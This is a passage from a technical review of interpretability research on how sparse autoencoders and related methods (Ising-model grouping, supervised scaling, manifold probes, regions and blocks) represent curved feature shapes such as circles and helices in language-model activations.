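This is probably because a narrow entry needs a threshold. To fire only within 30 degrees of its own direction at radius 1, an entry must output zero for readings below 0.87, the cosine of 30 degrees. With the same threshold, it fires up to 64 degrees away at radius 2 and never fires at radius 0.8. An entry without a threshold doesn't have this problem, because its strength doubles when the radius doubles.

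Features in language models vary in strength. For example, the weekday activations lie at different distances from the centre of their circle. Michaud and colleagues therefore think the case with varying radius is more realistic. They don't know how ripples, which spread a simple curve over many dimensions, would change the result.

If thousands of dictionary entries covered one simple shape, many of them would point in almost the same direction. Few did in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some had 10 to 100 entries with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the dictionary examined more closely, none of those neighbours activated across more than 250 million tokens. Similar pairs were more common in the image model InceptionV1, where they may be duplicates.

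The examples from language models also involve modest numbers of entries, such as the ten for Haiku's six-dimensional curve of character counts. The simulation with 97 million wasted entries shows what the training objective permits, but the usual problem seems to be a moderate number of entries that are hard to recognise as belonging together.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can represent a shape. In subspace capture, a fixed group of entries rebuilds every point on the shape to within a chosen error, using no more entries than the shape's embedding dimension. For example, two perpendicular entries can capture a circle if their strengths are $1+\cos\theta$ and $1+\sin\theta$ and a constant offset subtracts 1 along each direction. Without the offset, they would cover only a quarter of the circle.

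In shattering, many entries divide the shape among them, and almost no two are active at the same point. In dilution, many entries also cover the shape, but several are active at each point, and the active group changes gradually across the shape. The table gives an example of each for a circle.

| | Entries for the circle | Active at one point | What happens as the angle changes |
|---|---|---|---|
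| Capture | 2 | 2 | Both strengths change smoothly |
| Shattering | 12 | 1 | One entry switches off as the next switches on |
| Dilution | 12 | 4 | One member of the active group changes at a time |

A dictionary can have low reconstruction error in all three cases, so low error doesn't indicate which one it has learned. Dilution is the hardest to interpret, because the entries neither form a compact set of axes nor mark separate places.

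Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture is possible under certain conditions. Let $k$ be the shape's embedding dimension. The dictionary must contain $k$ entries that span exactly the subspace in which the shape lies, the autoencoder must rebuild the shape accurately, and no two entries anywhere in the dictionary may have a cosine similarity of

$$\frac{1}{2k-1}$$

or more. An ideal method for choosing the active entries would then capture the shape, with an error of the same order as the autoencoder's own.

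The limit on similarity is strict. It is 1/3 for a circle, so all entries must be more than 70 degrees apart, and 1/11 for a curve in six dimensions, which raises the minimum angle to about 85 degrees. The Mistral dictionaries in which Engels and colleagues found calendar circles exceed even the limit for a circle, because their method relied on entries with similarities above 0.5. The theorem also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised procedure. It shows that a dictionary of directions can hold a shape compactly, but gives little reason to expect that training will produce such a dictionary.

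To see what training produces, the team built an artificial benchmark with 48 known shapes in 128 dimensions. There were six versions of each of eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and flat discs. Each artificial activation was the sum of four points, each from a different shape. The autoencoders had 512 entries, of which the team allowed between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

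When very few entries were active, unrelated shapes shared the same entries. With more active, compact groups of entries captured the shapes, but with many active, redundant entries diluted the groups. Capture was best at about four active entries, which is surprising because four shapes that take up two or three dimensions each should need about ten. Another measure, based on which entries are active together, gave the clearest groups at 8 to 16 active entries, closer to what the definition of capture would suggest.

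### What happens in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder, with 32,768 or 65,536 entries, on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote or collected texts in which one concept varied, such as the year, the temperature, a colour or a person's age. For each concept, they picked one at a time the entries that best rebuilt its shape, then measured how well those entries rebuilt it without the others.

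The fit kept improving well after the number of entries reached the embedding dimension, where it would have leveled off if the autoencoders had captured the shapes. The team concludes that the autoencoders mostly dilute shapes, and notes that the total number of entries involved is often about ten times the embedding dimension.

Many entries covered a limited stretch of a shape, as tiling predicts. Among the entries for years, some tracked the decade, but others fired on years with the same last digit, such as 1903, 1913 and 1923. These last-digit entries don't cover a single stretch of the timeline, and someone who read only their strongest examples might not connect them with the decade entries.

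Different types of autoencoder also learned different entries. The team found only weak agreement between dictionaries in the directions of their entries, but strong agreement in how they responded to points on one particular shape. The choice of entries therefore depends partly on the autoencoder, but the arrangement of a concept's values is similar across dictionaries.

### Grouping entries by which ones fire together

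If a dictionary has broken up a shape, one can try to put the pieces back together. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe how neighbouring magnets influence one another. Let $s_i$ be 1 if entry $i$ is active on a token and −1 if it isn't. The model gives each pattern of active entries a probability

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big).$$

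The number $h_i$ accounts for how often entry $i$ fires in general. The coupling $J_{ij}$ describes how entries $i$ and $j$ affect each other when all other entries stay the same. Switching entry $j$ on multiplies the odds that entry $i$ is active by $e^{4J_{ij}}$. A coupling of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about seven, and a coupling of −0.5 divides them by about seven.

Fitting an Ising model differs from counting how often two entries fire together. Entries for snow and for wind speed may often fire together only because weather reports mention both. If a third entry marks weather reports, the Ising model can use it to account for the overlap and leave the coupling between snow and wind speed close to zero.

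The search has five steps:

1. Record which entries are active on each of many tokens, and ignore their strengths.
2. Fit the couplings by predicting each entry's state from the states of all the others, with a penalty that sets weak couplings to zero.
3. Divide the entries into groups with strong couplings inside each group, whether these are positive or negative.
4. Run PCA on each group's strengths, and keep the group if a few components account for most of the variation.
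5. Project the model's activations onto the directions of the group's entries and plot the result.

The search ignores the sign of a coupling when it forms groups because both signs can reveal a shape. Two entries that capture a circle fire together, so their coupling is positive, while twelve entries that shatter it exclude one another, so their couplings are negative. A diluted shape has couplings of both signs, which makes its group harder to separate from the rest of the dictionary.

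In a Llama dictionary with 32,768 entries, the method recovered groups the team already knew about, for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found one they hadn't looked for, which follows how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. This is useful because nobody had to supply labels for measurement error. But a plot of one new group doesn't show whether the model uses the shape, and the team did not report a steering test for it.

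### Why similar directions are not enough

Engels and colleagues grouped entries by cosine similarity. This worked for weekdays because neighbouring days on a flat circle point in similar directions, but entries for the same shape don't always do so. Two entries that together capture a circle are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is zero. If a curve twists through many dimensions, entries for neighbouring stretches can also be nearly perpendicular.

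To compare ways of grouping entries, Bhalla and colleagues took nine entries, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, and calculated the similarity of every pair with five measures. Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often one entry fires when another does separated the three concepts most clearly. Cosine similarity failed to separate them. The test is small, and it doesn't show that the Ising model is worth its extra complexity.

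Grouping by activity can also fail, because unrelated concepts can occur together. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) report in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they had little success with Ising-style couplings and similar methods on autoencoders for vision models. They also tested two other ways of regrouping entries on 128 artificial features, half straight and half curved. One, based on partial correlations, is closely related to the Ising model.

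When the features occurred independently, an ordinary autoencoder's best single entry recovered a feature with an average $R^2$ of 0.36. Regrouping the entries raised this to 0.60 with one method and 0.65 with partial correlations. When some features tended to occur together, the scores after regrouping fell to 0.41 with the first method and 0.59 with partial correlations. Bhalla and colleagues describe regrouping as a workaround until someone develops a tool that learns whole shapes directly.

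### Methods that start from a known concept

Researchers who already know which concept they want to study can skip the dictionary and work with the activations. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, start with a list of candidate shapes and test which one fits best. Each candidate specifies how far apart any two values should be. For example, on a circle of dates with a radius of 1, dates three months apart should be 1.41 apart, and dates six months apart should be 2 apart.

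The method fits a linear projection of the activations to reproduce these distances, then measures the error on held-out examples. It does the same for the other candidates, such as a line, a logarithmic line, a semicircle and a set of equally distant clusters.

Tiblias and colleagues applied the method to questions about time. One prompt gave three people's birthdays, followed by a question. When the question was who was the oldest, a circle of dates best fitted the activations at the end of the prompt. When the question was who was born in summer, clusters fitted best. The shape depends on the question and on the position in the prompt, so it isn't enough to describe the model as representing dates on a circle.

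The model also appears to use the directions the method finds. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding noise to a two-dimensional subspace for dates at the first layer made the answers less accurate. The same amount of noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the answers depend on the subspace, but it doesn't show that they depend on the circle rather than another shape in the same subspace.

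Choosing between candidate shapes is often difficult. For the locations of cities in Llama 3.2 3B, a sphere scored 2.29 (higher is better), compared with 2.07 for a cylinder and 1.93 for a flat map. For the concept of time, the team had to resample the data 500 times to distinguish between shapes with similar scores. They suggest that a model may represent the same concept with several valid shapes. A good score also can't rule out a shape that wasn't tested.

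The Manifold Probe, which Modell used to find the curve for time and the map of places in Llama 2-7b, needs the concept's value for every example, such as the release year of each song, but doesn't need a candidate shape. An ordinary probe predicts the year, while the Manifold Probe searches for any smooth function of the year that a linear map from the activation can predict well. It then looks for another function uncorrelated with the ones already found, and continues until the predictions become poor.

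For months on an ideal circle, the probe would find the cosine and sine of the month's angle. In a final step, it measures the direction $\mathbf{u}_k$ in which the activation moves as each function changes. The estimated shape is

$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\phi}}(z) = f_1(z)\,\mathbf{u}_1 + f_2(z)\,\mathbf{u}_2 + \cdots,$$

where $z$ is the concept's value. For places in the United States, the best function was easier to predict from the activations than either latitude or longitude. A probe limited to those two coordinates would have missed part of what the model represents. The main cost is data, since Modell estimates that a state-of-the-art model might need tens of thousands of labelled examples.

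### Methods that learn regions or blocks

Two other approaches need no labels and replace single directions with larger units. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) divides activation space into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a centre and the ten directions along which its activations vary most. The method describes an activation by the region it falls in and its position relative to that region's centre. Statisticians call this kind of model a mixture of factor analysers.

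In Llama 3.1 8B, one region covered uses of the word "National", and a broader one covered films, with directions that separated genres. Moving activations towards a region's centre usually steered the model better than using entries from a sparse autoencoder. Large concepts were still split across regions, such as the emotions, which several neighbouring regions covered. A researcher would again have to work out which regions belong together.

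Dividing activations into regions also works less well when an activation combines several concepts, such as the weekday and the city in a sentence about a Tuesday in Paris. With seven weekdays and 100 cities, 107 parts can describe every combination if each activation is the sum of a weekday part and a city part. A method that assigns each activation to a single region may need up to 700 regions.

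In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) still represent each activation as a sum, but each term comes from a dictionary block of a few directions instead of a single direction. Their block-sparse featurizer selects the blocks that respond most strongly to the activation and uses all the coordinates in each selected block. A circle can then occupy one block of two directions, and the angle around it can change without switching any block on or off.

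In a test on artificial sums of shapes, the best-matching block recovered a shape with an average $R^2$ of 0.93 to 0.97, depending on the version of the method. The best-matching sparse autoencoder entry reached 0.53, and the best-matching mixture region reached 0.38. The test favours blocks because the shapes lay in small flat subspaces and were added together, as the block method assumes.

Grouping directions into blocks also shortens the list of which ones are active. For a dictionary of 32,768 directions with 64 active at once, the list takes about 664 bits. If the same directions form 8,192 blocks of four, with 16 blocks active, it takes about 164 bits. Both descriptions also need 64 coordinates. In DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, Fel and colleagues found that blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest overall descriptions, even after they counted the coordinates, the errors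 and the dictionary.

They have not shown the same for a language model. They suspect that blocks would fit language poorly, much as single directions fit curved shapes poorly, and that language may need units that reflect hierarchy or change over time.

Blocks can split a shape even where they should work well. Jerpelea and Ananthram tested a block dictionary on their 128 artificial features and found an average $R^2$ of 0.77, about twice that of an ordinary autoencoder. But some curved features were still split between two blocks, each covering different directions of the shape, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. In other cases, up to three unrelated straight features shared a block. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%. In two real vision models, though, most features were still spread over several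 blocks.

The next table compares what each method needs before it can start.

| Method | Needs the concept's values | Needs a candidate shape | What it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering by cosine similarity | No | No | Groups of entries with similar directions |
| Ising model (Bhalla and colleagues) | No | No | Groups of entries whose activity is linked |
| Supervised scaling (Tiblias and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | The best fit among the proposed shapes |
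| Manifold Probe (Modell) | Yes | No | A smooth shape for one concept |
| Regions (Shafran and colleagues) | No | No | Centres with local directions |
| Blocks (Fel and colleagues) | No | No | Small subspaces that add up |

With the methods that need no labels, someone still has to look at a group, region or block afterwards and decide what it represents. The methods with labels start with an interpretation, but they would not have revealed the scale of measurement error that the Ising model revealed.

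### Whether shapes should be the basic units

Bhalla and colleagues argue that interpretability research should treat geometric objects, and not just single directions, as its basic units. They base this partly on three familiar complaints about sparse autoencoders: dictionaries trained on the same activations differ, steering with a single entry often works badly, and automatic labels can be misleading. All three would follow if entries are pieces of larger shapes. A curve can be cut up in many ways, moving along one piece's direction soon leaves the curve, and it is hard to infer the whole shape from the examples for one piece.

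This explanation is plausible, and the agreement between dictionaries on particular shapes supports it, but the same complaints could have other causes. For example, two dictionaries may differ because each has found a different selection of rare features. One could separate the explanations by checking whether entries that belong to known shapes are less stable between dictionaries than other entries.

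The nine concepts that Bhalla and colleagues use to argue that shapes are everywhere are also less varied than they seem. They chose concepts that can vary along a scale or cycle, and they classify temperature, age, formality and sentence length as lines and political bias as continuous in one dimension. The activations for these five may still curve, but if they lie on a straight line, an ordinary direction and an offset are enough to describe them. The circle of days, the helix of years and the curved surface of colours are better evidence for a new kind of unit.

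It can also be unclear which shape to use as the unit. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) notes that researchers have reported that models represent numbers on a helix, on separate circles for each digit, and on a line. These may be partial views of one representation, or different models and tasks may produce different shapes. Dictionaries of directions have a similar problem, which replacing directions with shapes doesn't remove.

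### How much of a dictionary belongs to shapes

None of these papers measures what share of a language model's dictionary belongs to curved shapes. Bhalla and colleagues name four groups that their search found in Llama but don't say how much of the dictionary such groups cover. Michaud and colleagues' comparison of neighbouring entries comes closest to a general check, but it would detect only very dense tiling. It would miss a circle whose entries are 50 degrees apart, as the weekdays are.

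Engels and colleagues found clear circles in fewer than 1% of the clusters they plotted, which gives a rough lower estimate. The true share could be much higher, because clustering by cosine similarity can miss shapes whose entries point in different directions.

The Ising method could provide a better estimate. Researchers would apply it to a whole dictionary, count the entries in groups that pass the PCA check, and repeat the search on shuffled data to see how many groups appear by chance. They would then need to test a random sample of the groups by steering, because entries can fire together and vary in few dimensions without forming a shape that the model uses. Applying the method to a dictionary of 32,768 entries involves about 537 million possible couplings.
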